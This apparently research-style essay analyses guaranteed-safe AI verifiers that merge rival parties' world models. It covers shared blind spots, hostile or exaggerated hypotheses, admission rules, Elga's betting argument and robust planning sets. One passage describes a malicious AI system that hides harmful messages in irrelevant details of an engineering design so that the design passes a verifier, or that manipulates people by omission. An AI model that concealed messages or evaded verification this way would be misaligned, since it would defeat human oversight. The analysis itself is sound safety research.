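In a hypothetical example, an AI system runs a chemical plant and can release its waste into a river or burn it. Parties A and B disagree about the river. Both assume the smoke from burning is harmless, but it actually has a 5% chance of poisoning people nearby.

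| Disposal | Harm under A | Harm under B | Merged model, 1% ceiling | Actual harm if B is right about the river |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| River | 0.8% | 1.4% | Fails | 1.4% |
| Burning | 0.1% | 0.2% | Passes | About 5% |

A's model alone would have allowed both methods. The merged model allows only burning, so the parties lose the safer method and gain no protection from the smoke. Adding fifty parties who also thought the smoke was harmless wouldn't change this.

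Rivals who disagree about a great deal may still share blind spots, particularly if they use similar AI systems to build their hypotheses. The defender in the 2024 discussion mentioned a network that was supposed to distinguish types of tank but learned to distinguish night from day, and an agent that was supposed to collect coins but learned to go to the right, and added that combining several networks doesn't help much in practice. The critic expected a Bayesian collection of networks to contain many with the same false pattern, unless its prior differed from the one implicit in ordinary training. Two rival companies could likewise make the same mistake if they trained their models on the same data.

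An AI system that searches for policies that pass the test could also find the blind spot. A defender in the other discussion gave the example of a malicious system that hides harmful messages in irrelevant details of an engineering design, which then passes the verifier. The defender proposed penalising complicated designs, because hidden messages would usually add complexity. The critic answered that a system can also manipulate people by leaving information out, and asked how anyone could rule out other methods.

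A party that knows it hasn't studied the smoke can protect itself by leaving the smoke's effects unspecified, as infra-Bayesian hypotheses allow. Its set of distributions then includes some under which burning is certain to cause harm, so burning fails the test. But somebody has to realise that the smoke might matter. If the parties left everything they hadn't studied unspecified, hardly any policy would pass.

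Davidad's plan includes AI services that look for sequences of events that the model permits but people would find very surprising. These services could reveal that a model allows something impossible, but not the danger from the smoke, which both models exclude. In the comments on his post, davidad also said he expects few gaps in basic science that an AI system could exploit, because existing data don't settle most open questions in physics, so an AI system would have as much trouble answering them as people do. This is some reassurance about unknown physics, but the designers of a chemical plant could still forget to consider smoke.

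Another defence is to monitor the world for signs that the model is wrong and switch the AI system to a safe mode if any appear. Air sensors around the plant might give enough warning, but parties who thought the smoke was harmless would have little reason to install them.

A union of the parties' hypotheses can't fix a blind spot they all share, and neither can pooling or evidence weighting, which start from the same hypotheses. A union has an advantage once a single party notices the danger, because that party's hypothesis is enough to make burning fail the worst-case test, whereas burning could still pass if the hypotheses were averaged. Parties who worry about blind spots therefore have a reason to invite contributors with different training and interests.

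### Elga's two bets

Elga (2010), in *Subjective Probabilities Should be Sharp*, argues that perfectly rational agents always have exact probabilities, because nobody can explain acceptably how someone with a range of probabilities should act. He holds this even for cases that seem to call for a range. In his example, a stranger pulls a tube of toothpaste, a live jellyfish and a travel-sized tube of toothpaste out of a bag. No exact probability that the next object will be toothpaste seems justified, so a range such as 10% to 80% seems more natural.

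Suppose an agent gives rain tomorrow a probability range of 10% to 80% and cares only about money. Someone offers the agent two bets, one right after the other. The agent knows from the start that both are coming and that its beliefs about rain won't change in between.

| Choice | If it rains | If it stays dry | Expected value at 10% | Expected value at 80% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dry bet only | −$10 | +$15 | $12.50 | −$5 |
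| Rain bet only | +$15 | −$10 | −$7.50 | $10 |
| Both bets | +$5 | +$5 | $5 | $5 |
| Neither bet | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Taking both bets guarantees $5, so Elga thinks it is irrational to refuse both. An agent with an exact probability p of rain never refuses both. On average, the dry bet gains 15 − 25p dollars and the rain bet gains 25p − 10, so the agent takes the dry bet if p is below 60% and the rain bet if p is above 40%, and every p meets at least one of these conditions. But a permissive rule such as E-admissibility, applied to each bet separately, lets an agent whose range for p includes 10% and 80% refuse the dry bet because it loses money on average if p is 80%, then refuse the rain bet because it loses money on average if p is 10%.

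Elga considers several repairs and rejects them all. The agent could bet as if the probability were 45%, the midpoint of its range. But it would value a $100 ticket on rain at exactly $45, which is as precise as the single probability it declined to give. It could narrow its range to between 60% and 80% after refusing the dry bet, but its opinion about the weather would then change without any evidence. It could follow a rule against refusing both bets. That rule would force it to accept the rain bet after refusing the dry one. An agent offered only the rain bet could still refuse it, even though both agents would stand to win or lose the same amounts.

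Maximin avoids the problem if the agent plans ahead. After accepting the dry bet, the agent would also accept the rain bet, because accepting guarantees $5 and refusing leaves a worst-case expected value of −$5. After refusing the dry bet, it would also refuse the rain bet, because accepting has a worst-case expected value of −$7.50. The agent can work this out in advance, so it sees the first choice as one between $5 and nothing, and accepts the dry bet. Elga accepted this correction in *Errata for Subjective probabilities should be sharp*, crediting it to Seidenfeld and to Sahlin and Weirich.

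He added that maximin can also require an agent to pay to avoid relevant information. Suppose the agent again gives rain a probability of 10% to 80%, and is offered a bet on a fair coin that it regards as independent of the weather. It wins $15 on heads and loses $10 on tails, so the bet has an expected value of $2.50. Before the agent decides, someone offers to reveal whether "heads" and "rain" match, meaning that both are true or both are false. If they match, the agent's probability of heads becomes 10% to 80%, the same as for rain. If they don't, it becomes 20% to 90%. Either way, the worst case is now an expected loss and the agent refuses the bet, so it would pay up to $2.50 not to be told. This happens because the agent updates each distribution separately and then chooses again. An agent that kept to its best complete plan, as the infra-Bayesian update allows, would take the bet whatever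 it heard.

Chandler, in *Subjective Probabilities Need Not Be Sharp*, replies that Elga's only proof against sets concerns E-admissibility, one of the more permissive rules. Even that proof is incomplete, because it calculates the value of each bet as if the agent would not take the other. Chandler also shows that at least one well-known rule for sets satisfies a slightly weaker version of Elga's principle, and says that Elga gives no reason to insist on the stronger one. Bradley and Steele (2014), in *Should subjective probabilities be sharp?*, also argue that Elga's assumptions are too strong. Levi accepted that a rational agent might refuse both bets, because he saw no duty to use the same distribution for both choices.

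Mahtani (2016), in *Imprecise Probabilities and Unstable Betting Behaviour*, defends a stronger version of Elga's argument. The planning reply requires the agent to predict what it will do when the rain bet arrives. Under a permissive rule the agent can't, because the rule lets it either accept or refuse. Mahtani argues that people with imprecise probabilities bet unpredictably in general, which would undermine the reply for maximin and similar rules too. She allows that defenders of sets of probabilities may have an answer, but thinks it would have significant drawbacks.

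Elga's objection concerns rules for choosing, so it doesn't affect a ceiling on the probability of harm that applies to complete policies. If harm means losing money, taking both bets or neither can't cause harm, while the highest probability of harm is 80% for the dry bet alone and 90% for the rain bet alone. A 1% ceiling therefore allows only "both" and "neither". The parties can then choose "both", which is worth more than "neither" under every distribution. Even E-admissibility rules out "neither" when the agent chooses among complete policies.

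The problem returns if the verifier checks one action at a time. It would reject the dry bet for its 80% chance of a loss and the rain bet for its 90% chance, so the agent would miss a certain gain. Similarly, in a water system, opening only an inlet might flood a tank and opening only an outlet might drain it, but opening both keeps the level steady. A verifier that checked each valve separately would forbid both actions. To approve the safe combination, it has to evaluate them together and make sure the AI system can't carry out one without the other.

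## Whether a hostile party can abuse the right to add hypotheses

A merged model rules out any policy that is too dangerous under at least one party's submitted hypothesis, even if some of the other parties lie. But the same rule lets a single liar block policies that everyone else considers safe.

### One party against every policy

Suppose party C joins A and B and submits a hypothesis under which every policy except doing nothing causes harm for certain.

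| Policy | Harm under A | Harm under B | Harm under C | Highest | Equal-weight average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fast | 0.2% | 1.5% | 100% | 100% | 33.9% |
| Slow | 0.1% | 0.8% | 100% | 100% | 33.6% |
| Do nothing | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Adding C rules out the slow policy and leaves doing nothing as the parties' only safe option. C can do this without evidence or allies, and A and B can't reverse it by adding hypotheses of their own, because an added hypothesis never enlarges the safe set.

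Averaging doesn't solve the problem. If C has weight w and A and B share the rest equally, the average probability of harm from the slow policy is

(1 − w) × 0.45% + w × 100%.

This exceeds 1% whenever w is above (1 − 0.45)/(100 − 0.45), or about 0.55%. If all parties had equal weight and the others' estimates averaged 0.45%, C alone could block the slow policy in a group of 180. Geometric pooling is even easier to exploit. C gives "no harm" a probability of zero, so the pool does too, however small C's weight is.

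The parties could keep C's weight below 0.55%, but they would have to know in advance that C is hostile. If they gave every newcomer such a small weight, sincere newcomers would get no protection, because a policy could pass even if one of them thought it was certain to cause harm.

### Contradictory beliefs and the do-nothing baseline

Two sincere parties can also leave an AI system with no policy that both consider safe. Suppose the system could run a vaccination campaign during an epidemic. Party A thinks the vaccine is dangerous and the disease is mild, while party B thinks the vaccine is safe and the disease is severe.

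| Policy | Harm under A | Harm under B |
|---|---|---|
| Vaccinate | 5% | 0.1% |
| Do nothing | 0.1% | 5% |

Neither policy passes a 1% ceiling. Choosing between them at random doesn't help, because the harm under A and the harm under B always add up to 5.1%, so at least one of them is 2.55% or more. In practice, if the verifier rejects every policy, nobody gets vaccinated. That is the worst outcome according to B, and it happens without anyone approving it.

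The example specification in ARIA's *Safeguarded AI Programme Thesis* (2024), which compares acting with doing nothing, avoids an empty safe set. It requires that

P(someone is harmed if the AI acts, and that person is not harmed if the AI does nothing) < 0.01%.

The calculation compares two hypothetical runs of the world model with the same random events, one with the AI controller and one with a controller that does nothing. A set of random events counts towards the total only if at least one person is harmed in the first run and unharmed in the second.

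There are good reasons to define harm by comparison. *Counterfactual harm* (Richens, Beard and Thompson, 2022) shows that any definition based only on what actually happens must violate basic intuitions in some cases. For example, an absolute ceiling would count deaths from the disease against a vaccination campaign that did nothing to cause them.

Under this definition, doing nothing always passes. Its two runs are identical, so nobody can be harmed in one and unharmed in the other. The probability of this is zero under every hypothesis, including any that C might submit, so the safe set of a merged model is never empty.

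However, the definition favours whoever prefers the status quo. Suppose all the harm from vaccinating comes from the vaccine and falls on people who would otherwise have stayed well. Vaccinating still has a 5% probability of harm under A's hypothesis, which alone makes it fail a 1% ceiling, so doing nothing is the only policy left. The 5% risk that B sees in doing nothing no longer counts. No hypothesis B adds about the disease can make doing nothing fail or remove A's estimate for the vaccine.

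The specification also gives no weight to the people a policy saves. A campaign that saves a thousand people and injures one person who would otherwise have stayed well counts as harmful.

The parties would also have to agree on what counts as doing nothing. If an AI system already runs a power grid, doing nothing could mean keeping the current settings, handing control to human operators or switching the system off. Whichever policy is defined as doing nothing can never fail the test, so whoever chooses the definition decides which policy gets that exemption.

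Comparing each policy with the best one available under each hypothesis would treat A and B alike. Vaccinating causes 4.9 percentage points more harm than necessary under A, and doing nothing causes 4.9 points more than necessary under B. But if the parties allowed at most one point of unnecessary harm, both policies would fail and the safe set would be empty again.

A revised version of ARIA's thesis offers another solution, which is to give each system a backup policy that it switches to when its main policy fails verification. The backup performs less well but has stronger guarantees across a wider range of situations. If A and B had agreed before the epidemic on a backup of vaccinating only volunteers, they could still do that if a later objection blocked the full campaign. But C could submit a hypothesis against the backup too, unless the parties had agreed to exempt it from new objections.

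### Hypotheses that past data cannot refute

C's claim that every active policy is certain to cause harm is easy to refute. If the slow policy has ever run without causing harm, C's hypothesis gave that observation zero probability, so even the ordinary way of updating a credal set removes the hypothesis. The run must have taken place before C joined, or somewhere the test doesn't apply, because a merged model that includes C's hypothesis wouldn't allow the policy to run.

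C can easily make a better hypothesis by copying A's and adding one exception, that a disaster occurs the first time the system follows a policy it hasn't followed before. Until then, the copy gives every observation the same probability as A's original, so past data can't favour either one.

Leike and Hutter (2015), in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, prove that such a hypothesis can control even an ideal learner indefinitely. Their learner is AIXI, a theoretical agent that considers every environment a computer could simulate and takes the actions with the highest expected reward. For any policy a computer could follow, they construct a "dogmatic prior" that makes AIXI stick to it. The prior gives most of its weight to an environment that behaves as AIXI would otherwise expect while AIXI follows the policy, but gives no further reward once AIXI deviates.

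The construction has a parameter ε, which can be arbitrarily small. Rewards are scaled so that the best possible future is worth 1. If ε is 0.05, the punishing environment has a weight of 1/1.05, or about 95%. It keeps this weight as long as AIXI obeys, because its predictions have been as good as the alternative's, so deviating is worth at most 0.05/1.05, or about 0.048. AIXI therefore obeys whenever it would otherwise expect the policy to be worth more than 0.05, even if another policy would actually earn it twenty times as much.

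*Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016) describes a version in which every environment has its own punishing copy. C adds such a copy of A's hypothesis and could add one of B's too.

Leike and Hutter say that extra exploration can reduce the problem, and *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) suggests Thompson sampling. A Thompson sampler that gives the punishing environment a weight of 95% would draw the alternative about one time in twenty and might then try the forbidden action. If it then received any reward, it could rule out the punishing environment. This experiment is reasonable for an agent that can recover from a mistake, but here the agent would be taking an action that it thinks has a 95% chance of ruining its entire future. A worst-case test wouldn't allow the experiment.

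True warnings about traps can look the same as C's invention. Suppose scientists want to release mosquitoes with a gene drive, a genetic change designed to spread through a wild population. Someone may warn, correctly, that the gene will jump to another species and that nobody will be able to recall it. Nobody has released such mosquitoes before, so the warning and its denial both fit every past observation.

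Unlike C's exception, the warning makes claims that people can check before the release. For example, it implies that the two species can interbreed, which scientists could test in cages. The parties could therefore require anyone who predicts a trap to explain how it would work and to name at least one step that a contained trial could test. This would stop a lazy saboteur, but a more determined one could invent a mechanism that takes years to test. A sincere party who fears a trap that gives no early sign might also be unable to meet the requirement.

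### Rules for admitting hypotheses

The parties can't avoid the problem by admitting every hypothesis. Leike and Hutter prove that if the class contains all computable environments, every policy is Pareto optimal, meaning that no other policy does at least as well in every environment and better in some. However foolish a policy is, some hypothesis favours it, so a set of all hypotheses provides no unanimous reason to reject it in favour of another.

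Some rule for admitting hypotheses is therefore necessary, but ARIA's plans do not include one. ARIA's 2026 thesis includes the question of how to combine the preferences of people with different attitudes to risk, but neither it nor ARIA's 2024 call for research on governance covers disagreements about facts.

The next table shows how five possible rules would treat two hostile hypotheses and a correct warning that only one party gives.

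| Rule | C: every active policy is fatal | C: A's hypothesis plus a trap | Correct warning from one party |
|---|---|---|---|
| Likelihood test | Out after one harmless run | In | In, unless the data mislead |
| Complexity limit | In | In, if A's hypothesis is well under the limit | Out if it takes too long to describe |
| Quota of vetoes | Counts until C's vetoes run out | Counts until C's vetoes run out | Counts until the party's vetoes run out |
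| Ignoring the highest estimate | No effect | No effect | No effect |
| Neutral panel | Almost certainly out | Out if the panel demands a mechanism | Depends on the panel |

#### A likelihood test

A likelihood test, which drops hypotheses that fit the data badly, would remove C's crude claim but not C's copy of A's hypothesis. If A's hypothesis fits the data best, the copy fits equally well, so no threshold can exclude the copy without also excluding the original.

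With a threshold of one tenth, the rule drops B's hypothesis after the 176 harmless runs of the fast policy, which favour A by ten to one. If B is right, there is still a 7% chance of seeing that many harmless runs in a row, and the system would then adopt a policy that breaks the ceiling. So the test may remove an honest party that made a risky prediction, while keeping C, whose hypothesis makes no predictions about anything observed so far.

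#### A complexity limit

A limit on the length of a hypothesis would exclude claims with long lists of arbitrary exceptions and hypotheses so long that the verifier would take too much time to check them. In one design mentioned in the first ARIA thesis, the system switches to its backup controller if certification runs out of time, so a hostile party could block a policy just by making it slow to check.

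But "everything except doing nothing is fatal" is one of the shortest possible hypotheses. A length limit generous enough to admit a realistic model of a power grid would certainly admit it too. Among sincere parties, the limit is most likely to exclude those with complicated hypotheses, such as an ecologist who expects harm only after several species have affected one another.

A hypothesis's complexity could instead set its weight in an average. Suppose each extra bit of description halves the weight, and A and B have equally long hypotheses. If the trap takes seven bits to describe, which is less than one typed letter, C's copy of A's hypothesis gets about 0.39% of the total weight. The slow policy's average harm is then about 0.84%, so the policy passes. But the weights make no difference in the worst-case test.

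Even when hypotheses are averaged, the length of a description depends on the language it is written in. Leike and Hutter point out that switching to another reference computer changes the length of the shortest description by at most a constant. This adds only a limited number of errors for a system that just predicts. But it can completely change what an agent does, since a language with a short word for "disaster after any new action" gives that trap a short description. They say that nobody has found a natural choice of reference computer. Rival parties would therefore have to agree on the modelling language before they could agree on what counts as simple.

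#### A quota per party

Limiting the number of hypotheses per party doesn't help, because C needs only one. The parties would have to limit vetoes instead, for example by letting each party block ten of the next hundred proposals. C would then save its vetoes for the most valuable policies. A sincere party that found twelve dangerous proposals would have to let two of them through, and its opponents could exhaust its vetoes by proposing ten obviously dangerous policies first.

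A quota also gives C a reason to split into several organisations. Kolly and Segerie list the choice of stakeholders as an unsolved problem in davidad's plan and mention countries, religions, companies and future generations as candidates. Duplicates don't affect the union, so it avoids much of this problem, but every quota depends on who counts as a party.

#### Dropping the most extreme hypotheses

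The parties could ignore the k highest estimates of harm for each policy. With k = 1, the highest remaining estimate is 0.8% for the slow policy, which passes, and 1.5% for the fast policy, which fails. This is the same result as if C had never joined.

But if C really hadn't joined, the rule would ignore B's estimate instead, and the fast policy would pass with A's 0.2%. B's estimate therefore counts only if someone else makes a more extreme one. In general, a policy fails only if at least k + 1 hypotheses put its harm above the ceiling. This protects the parties from up to k hostile submissions, but it also ignores a correct warning if k or fewer submissions support it. Each party can make only one submission, because otherwise C could submit k + 1 slightly different hypotheses.

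The parties have to fix k in advance. If they instead ignored the highest 10% of estimates, C could use optimistic hypotheses to get a dangerous policy approved. Suppose two of ten hypotheses put a policy above the ceiling. The parties ignore one of them, and the policy fails because of the other. If C adds ten hypotheses under which the policy is safe, the parties ignore two of the twenty, and the policy passes. They would lose the union's most important property, that nobody can get a policy approved by adding a hypothesis.

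They also have to drop hypotheses before adding any mixtures. A convex set that contains C's hypothesis also contains infinitely many mixtures that are almost the same as it, so removing only the most extreme member would achieve nothing.

#### A neutral panel

A panel of experts could judge the reasons behind a hypothesis, which none of the other rules takes into account. It could reject the copy of A's hypothesis because C gave no mechanism for the disaster, and keep a lone warning because its mechanism was plausible. It could also explain its decisions and reverse them.

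But the parties started with a union because they couldn't agree on whose beliefs were credible, and they would need to agree on a panel to decide this. C might object to every proposed member. Experts with similar training may also reject an unusual hypothesis that turns out to be right. A sincere minority is most vulnerable when its view is new, since few established experts are likely to share it.

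A combination of rules would probably work better than any single one. The parties could ignore the highest estimate for each policy by default, but let a panel restore it if the party that submitted it gave a testable mechanism. C could no longer block a policy alone, and a lone party with a good argument would still have a chance. But if the panel rejected a correct warning, the parties would have no further protection. In its 2024 call, ARIA suggests that researchers could "red-team" the governance of the organisation it planned to fund, or look for ways to exploit it. Parties could test an admission rule the same way before relying on it.

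### Exaggeration

An admission rule also affects what the parties choose to report. Suppose B cares only about safety, so it wants to block a policy if its own estimate of harm is above the 1% ceiling and approve it otherwise. In the worst-case test, B can't do better than report its estimate honestly, because an honest report above the ceiling already blocks the policy, and exaggerating a lower estimate could only block a policy that B wants to approve.

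An average doesn't have this advantage. B thinks the fast policy has a 1.5% probability of harm, but the average of the parties' honest estimates is 0.85%, so the policy passes. By claiming 1.9%, B can raise the average to 1.05% and block it. If A wants the policy enough to claim that it is perfectly safe, B has to claim more than 2% to block it. Each party has a reason to exaggerate further, and the average soon becomes a poor guide to the real risk.

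If a party has other motives, honesty is no longer its best strategy in the worst-case test. Suppose B sells a product that competes with the slow policy. B believes the probability of harm is 0.8%, but it could claim 1.1%. That would block the policy as effectively as C's claim of 100% and be much harder to expose. If the true figure is 0.8%, it would take about 5,000 runs on average, about forty of them harmful, for the evidence to favour that figure over 1.1% by ten to one. An intelligent saboteur would therefore choose a plausible estimate just high enough to exceed the ceiling.

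Dropping the highest estimate would defeat that lie if no other party put the policy above the ceiling. But parties that benefit from blocking a policy could agree to submit similar exaggerations, and k would then have to be at least the size of their group.

### Blocking as a bargaining threat

C may want a share of the slow policy's benefit rather than to stop the policy. If the policy brings a benefit of 6 units and C can block it, C can offer to withdraw its hypothesis in return for a share. If the three parties divide the benefit equally, C gets 2 units for giving up a claim it never believed. If four parties each threaten to block the policy unless they get 2 units, their demands add up to 8 units, more than the policy brings, and everyone may end up with nothing.

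The threat is most convincing when C loses little from inaction. The do-nothing baseline strengthens the threat by guaranteeing that inaction stays available. In the vaccination example, A could demand concessions in return for withdrawing its claims about the vaccine. B has nothing similar to offer, because its claims about the disease don't block anything.

The parties could agree that nobody may withdraw a hypothesis as part of a deal, and that only evidence or a panel can remove it. The log in davidad's version-control system would help them enforce this. But C could still threaten to submit a hypothesis unless the others paid, and that threat needn't appear in any log. The rule would also make it harder for an honest party to withdraw a mistaken hypothesis.

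A and B can also threaten to leave. If they can run the AI system without C's consent, C can't demand more than they would lose by excluding C. A shared test therefore gives a hostile party the most power when the others most need its cooperation, such as in an agreement between governments that each control dangerous systems.

### Withholding a hypothesis

A party can also do harm by not using its right to add hypotheses. Suppose A discovers that the slow policy has a 3% probability of harm, but A will receive most of the benefit and other people will suffer most of the harm. So A submits its old estimate of 0.1%. B's honest estimate is 0.8%, so the policy passes.

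No admission rule can stop A from withholding a hypothesis, because admission rules apply only to hypotheses that someone has submitted. An approved policy is guaranteed to be safe only if at least one hypothesis in the set is roughly correct, and here the only party that knows the correct one has a reason to hide it. The parties could make A liable for harm it knew about, or allow anyone to submit hypotheses, including A's own employees, though open submission would also make sabotage easier.

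A party can also withhold data. *Imprecise Probability I*, a forum comment, describes someone who shows you that an event happened whenever it does, but makes sure you never find out when it doesn't. The comment concludes that you should bet on the event, because you can lose the bet only if you learn that the event didn't happen. What you see is therefore a poor guide to how often the event happens.

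Selective publication could also remove a correct hypothesis from a merged model. Suppose A runs the trials of the fast policy and publishes only the harmless ones. After 176 published runs, a likelihood test that assumes the record is complete would drop B's hypothesis, and the fast policy would pass. But A could have collected 176 harmless runs under either hypothesis by discarding the others, so the published runs are no evidence about which hypothesis is correct. To prevent this, the parties would need to register every trial before it starts and count unreported results as possible harm.

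The comment also gives a reason to keep a wide range of probabilities when others may be hiding information. It compares the gap between an event's upper and lower probabilities to the gap between the buying and selling prices of a share. Dealers widen the price gap when a company is about to report its earnings, to protect themselves against traders with private information. Parties who suspect one another of withholding evidence could similarly keep more hypotheses in the merged model than the published data would justify, but the extra hypotheses would rule out more policies.

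### Making parties bet on their claims

Singh and colleagues' work on AI regulation is the closest formal study of these incentives. They proved that perfect enforcement is possible exactly when the rule-breaking distributions form a credal set. The enforcement works by making providers bet on their own compliance.

Each provider pays a fee to enter the market and chooses a licence, which determines how much it may earn given the evidence about its service. The regulator offers only licences under which no rule-breaking provider can expect to earn more than the fee. Every compliant provider must be able to find at least one licence it expects to profit from. A provider that knows it breaks the rule then chooses to stay out, and the regulator doesn't need to see inside its models.

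The proof uses the linearity of expected earnings in the provider's distribution. If two distributions lose money on every licence, any mixture of them does too. The distributions that a set of licences excludes therefore form a convex set, which Singh and colleagues show is also closed. Conversely, if the rule-breaking distributions form a credal set, a linear function can separate any compliant distribution from all of them, and the regulator can rescale that function to make a licence.

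This is a problem for checklists. Suppose a rule requires at least 80% accuracy for each of two groups of users. One model is 70% accurate for the first group and 100% for the second, and another has the reverse accuracies. Both break the rule, but a provider that chooses between them with equal probability for each user is 85% accurate for both groups, so it meets the rule. No set of licences can exclude both models without also excluding the mixture.

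Singh and colleagues also tested the licences on models that classify photographs of birds. Most waterbirds in the training data appeared against water, so an ordinarily trained model often relied on the background, which the rule prohibited. A second model was trained to do well on the hardest group of photographs. The licence fee was 15 and the maximum payout was 250. After 300 calibration photographs, the second model's licence rose to the maximum, while the first model's never recovered the fee.

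The theorem doesn't protect a merged model from party C. It concerns one regulator, who has already decided what breaks the rule, and one provider, who tries to get around it. C can help write the rule, so it doesn't need to get around it. The theorem also doesn't rule out absurd rules. The set of all distributions is a credal set, so a regulator that prohibited everything would fully satisfy the condition by excluding every provider.

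The parties might adapt the idea of betting by requiring a deposit with each hypothesis. The deposit would grow if the hypothesis predicted later evidence better than its rivals and shrink if it did worse. B would expect to profit from an honest estimate and lose money on an exaggerated one. But Singh and colleagues assume that providers avoid bets they expect to lose, and C might accept losing a deposit if delaying its rivals was worth more. A poor but sincere party might be unable to afford the deposit.

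Deposits also don't work for traps. A bet on C's copy of A's hypothesis can be settled only if the system tries the new policy, and the worst-case test rules this out while the hypothesis is in the set, so C would never lose its deposit. If the warning was true and somebody ignored it, the party that gave it might not survive to collect its winnings. Betting is therefore useful mainly for claims that contained trials or ordinary operation can settle, such as whether the slow policy causes harm in 0.8% or 1.1% of runs.

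## What the worst-case test costs in usefulness

Even if every party is sincere, the worst-case test can reject useful policies. Sometimes this is a reasonable consequence of taking a party's fears seriously. But the way planners calculate the worst case can also rule out a plan that every party would approve.

### Ten parties and ten stages

Suppose an AI system has a plan with ten stages, and each of ten parties thinks a different stage is the dangerous one. Each party gives its own stage a 1% probability of harm and the other nine none. All ten agree that the whole plan has a 1% probability of harm, so it passes a 1% ceiling in the merged model. But if the worst case can use a different party's hypothesis at each stage, every stage carries a 1% danger and the total is

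1 − 0.99¹⁰ ≈ 9.6%.

The earlier two-step example had the same problem, which gets worse as plans get longer. With a hundred parties and a hundred stages, the total is 63%, although each party's own figure is still 1%.

The correct figure depends on why each party thinks the other stages are safe. If accident records show that 1% of such plans cause harm, but not at which stage, the ten dangers can't all be real and 1% is correct. But if each party is a specialist who studied only one stage and assumed the rest were safe, all ten may be right about their own stages. If they are, the true risk is 9.6%, and the union approves a plan nearly ten times as dangerous as the ceiling allows. The union's guarantee requires at least one hypothesis to be right about the whole plan, so specialists should leave the other stages unspecified or combine their findings into one hypothesis before the test.

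### Why planners accept rectangular sets

Planning researchers often describe a system as a Markov decision process, which lists its possible states, the available actions, and the probability of each next state given the current state and action. A robust version replaces the exact probabilities with a set of possible ones, and the planner looks for the policy with the best worst case. *Robust Markov Decision Processes* (Grand-Clément, 2026) calls a set rectangular if the probabilities at each state can vary independently of those at other states, just as a rectangle contains every combination of its horizontal and vertical coordinates. The set that gives 9.6% is rectangular, unlike the set that gives 1%.

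Planners accept the extra pessimism because it makes the calculation easy. In 2005, Garud Iyengar and, separately, Arnab Nilim and Laurent El Ghaoui showed that planners can solve robust problems with rectangular sets by dynamic programming, which works backwards from the end. In the ten-stage plan, the worst-case chance of harm is 1% for the last stage, 1% + 99% × 1% = 1.99% for the last two, 2.97% for the last three, and so on up to 9.6% for all ten. Each step needs only the worst choice at one stage and the previous result, so ten short calculations replace a search through 1,024 combinations. To get 1% instead of 9.6%, the planner would have to keep track of whether the one dangerous stage had already occurred.

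Without rectangular sets, even finding the worst case for a single policy can be NP-hard, which means that nobody knows a method that solves every large case in a reasonable time. Grand-Clément shows this by adapting a proof about routes. A traveller moves at random among n towns linked by one-way roads and earns a reward on each visit to the home town. The probabilities of the moves are uncertain, but those of leaving each town must add up to 1, and so must those of arriving at it. The rule about arrivals makes the set non-rectangular because it links the probabilities at different towns. The worst case keeps the traveller away from home for as long as possible. The average time between visits can't exceed n steps, and the traveller can take exactly n steps every time only if the roads allow a tour that visits every town once. Calculating the worst case would therefore reveal whether such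 a tour exists, which is a famously hard problem.

A merged model with a short list of hypotheses avoids this difficulty, since the verifier can do one ordinary calculation for each hypothesis. Finding a good policy may still be hard. *Computational Hardness of Static Distributionally Robust Markov Decision Processes* (2025) describes a non-rectangular problem in which checking a policy only requires solving two systems of linear equations, but finding the best policy is NP-hard. This suits guaranteed-safe AI fairly well, because its verifier only has to check policies. If the AI system's search misses the best safe policy, the parties get less benefit but are no less safe.

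According to *Revisiting Subgradient Dominance in Robust MDPs* (2026), deciding whether a robust planning problem with constraints has any acceptable policy is NP-hard, even when the set of transition probabilities is rectangular. If their planner finds no acceptable policy, the parties may be unable to tell whether none exists or the planner missed it.

The sets that statisticians produce are often not rectangular. *Non-Rectangular Average-Reward Robust MDPs* (2026) gives the example of joint confidence regions, which are sets of values for several quantities that are plausible together. In a simple case, the accident records limit the total danger of the ten stages to about 1%, so more danger at one stage leaves less for the others. A rectangular set keeps the range for each stage, from 0 to 1%, but discards the limit on the total.

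Researchers have looked for sets that are less pessimistic but still easy to use. In one kind, called r-rectangular, a few shared factors, such as the weather, influence the probabilities at many states. But in *Dynamic Programming-Compatible Uncertainty Sets in Robust Markov Decision Processes*, Grand-Clément, Si and Wang (2024) prove that only rectangular sets work with dynamic programming in general. They also show that if rewards don't depend on the next state, an r-rectangular set has the same worst case as the smallest rectangular set containing it. The worst weather is whatever makes bad next states most likely, and it is the same at every state the weather affects, so choosing it separately at each state gives the same result.

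### What happens to learning

Rectangular sets can also remove the benefit of learning. In one of Grand-Clément's examples, an agent repeatedly chooses between two actions. Under one hypothesis, the first action always succeeds and the second always fails. Under the other, the reverse is true. A policy that ignores the past can guarantee only half the maximum reward, by choosing at random every time. A better policy chooses at random once, then repeats the action if it succeeded and switches if it failed. If each attempt counts 81% as much as the one before, this policy guarantees 90.5% of the maximum.

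That guarantee disappears if the modeller makes the set convex at each step. The set then includes a hypothesis under which both actions succeed half the time, whatever happened before, and no policy can get more than half the maximum under it. A modeller who wants convexity can keep the guarantee by mixing hypotheses over whole histories instead. If there is a 50% chance that the first hypothesis is true forever and a 50% chance that the second is, the agent can still learn which one holds.

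For convex rectangular sets, there is always an optimal policy that depends only on the current state. This makes planning much simpler, but it also means the agent can't improve its worst-case guarantee by remembering what it has seen.

### The price of robustness

Parties can also choose a limit between one dangerous stage and ten. Dimitris Bertsimas and Melvyn Sim developed this idea for optimisation in *The Price of Robustness* (2004), and people now use the title to mean the benefit lost by protecting against the worst case. Their method protects against a limited number of quantities taking their worst values, because all of them are unlikely to do so at once.

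In the planning version, which Grand-Clément calls "Lightning-Does-not-Strike-Twice", the worst case can depart from a standard model at most k times. The next table applies such limits to the ten-stage plan. Its last column covers a different plan, in which each stage brings one unit of benefit and may have a 0.3% danger. The parties can drop stages from that plan to stay within a 1% ceiling.

| Dangerous stages allowed | Worst case with ten stages at 1% | Stages permitted at 0.3% each |
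|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.0% | 10 |
| 2 | 2.0% | 10 |
| 3 | 3.0% | 10 |
| 4 | 3.9% | 3 |
| 10 | 9.6% | 3 |

The usefulness lost to robustness, shown in the last column, is zero for limits of up to three dangerous stages, then jumps to seven of the ten units and stays there through a limit of ten. The choice between three and four therefore matters a great deal, but parties have no reason to argue over four versus ten.

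To choose a limit, the parties need some idea of how likely several dangers are to occur together. If each stage independently has a 10% chance of being dangerous, the chance that more than three of the ten are dangerous is about 1.3%. But parties who can agree on those probabilities have less need for an unweighted set. The calculation also fails if one cause, such as a badly trained crew, makes all ten stages dangerous at once.

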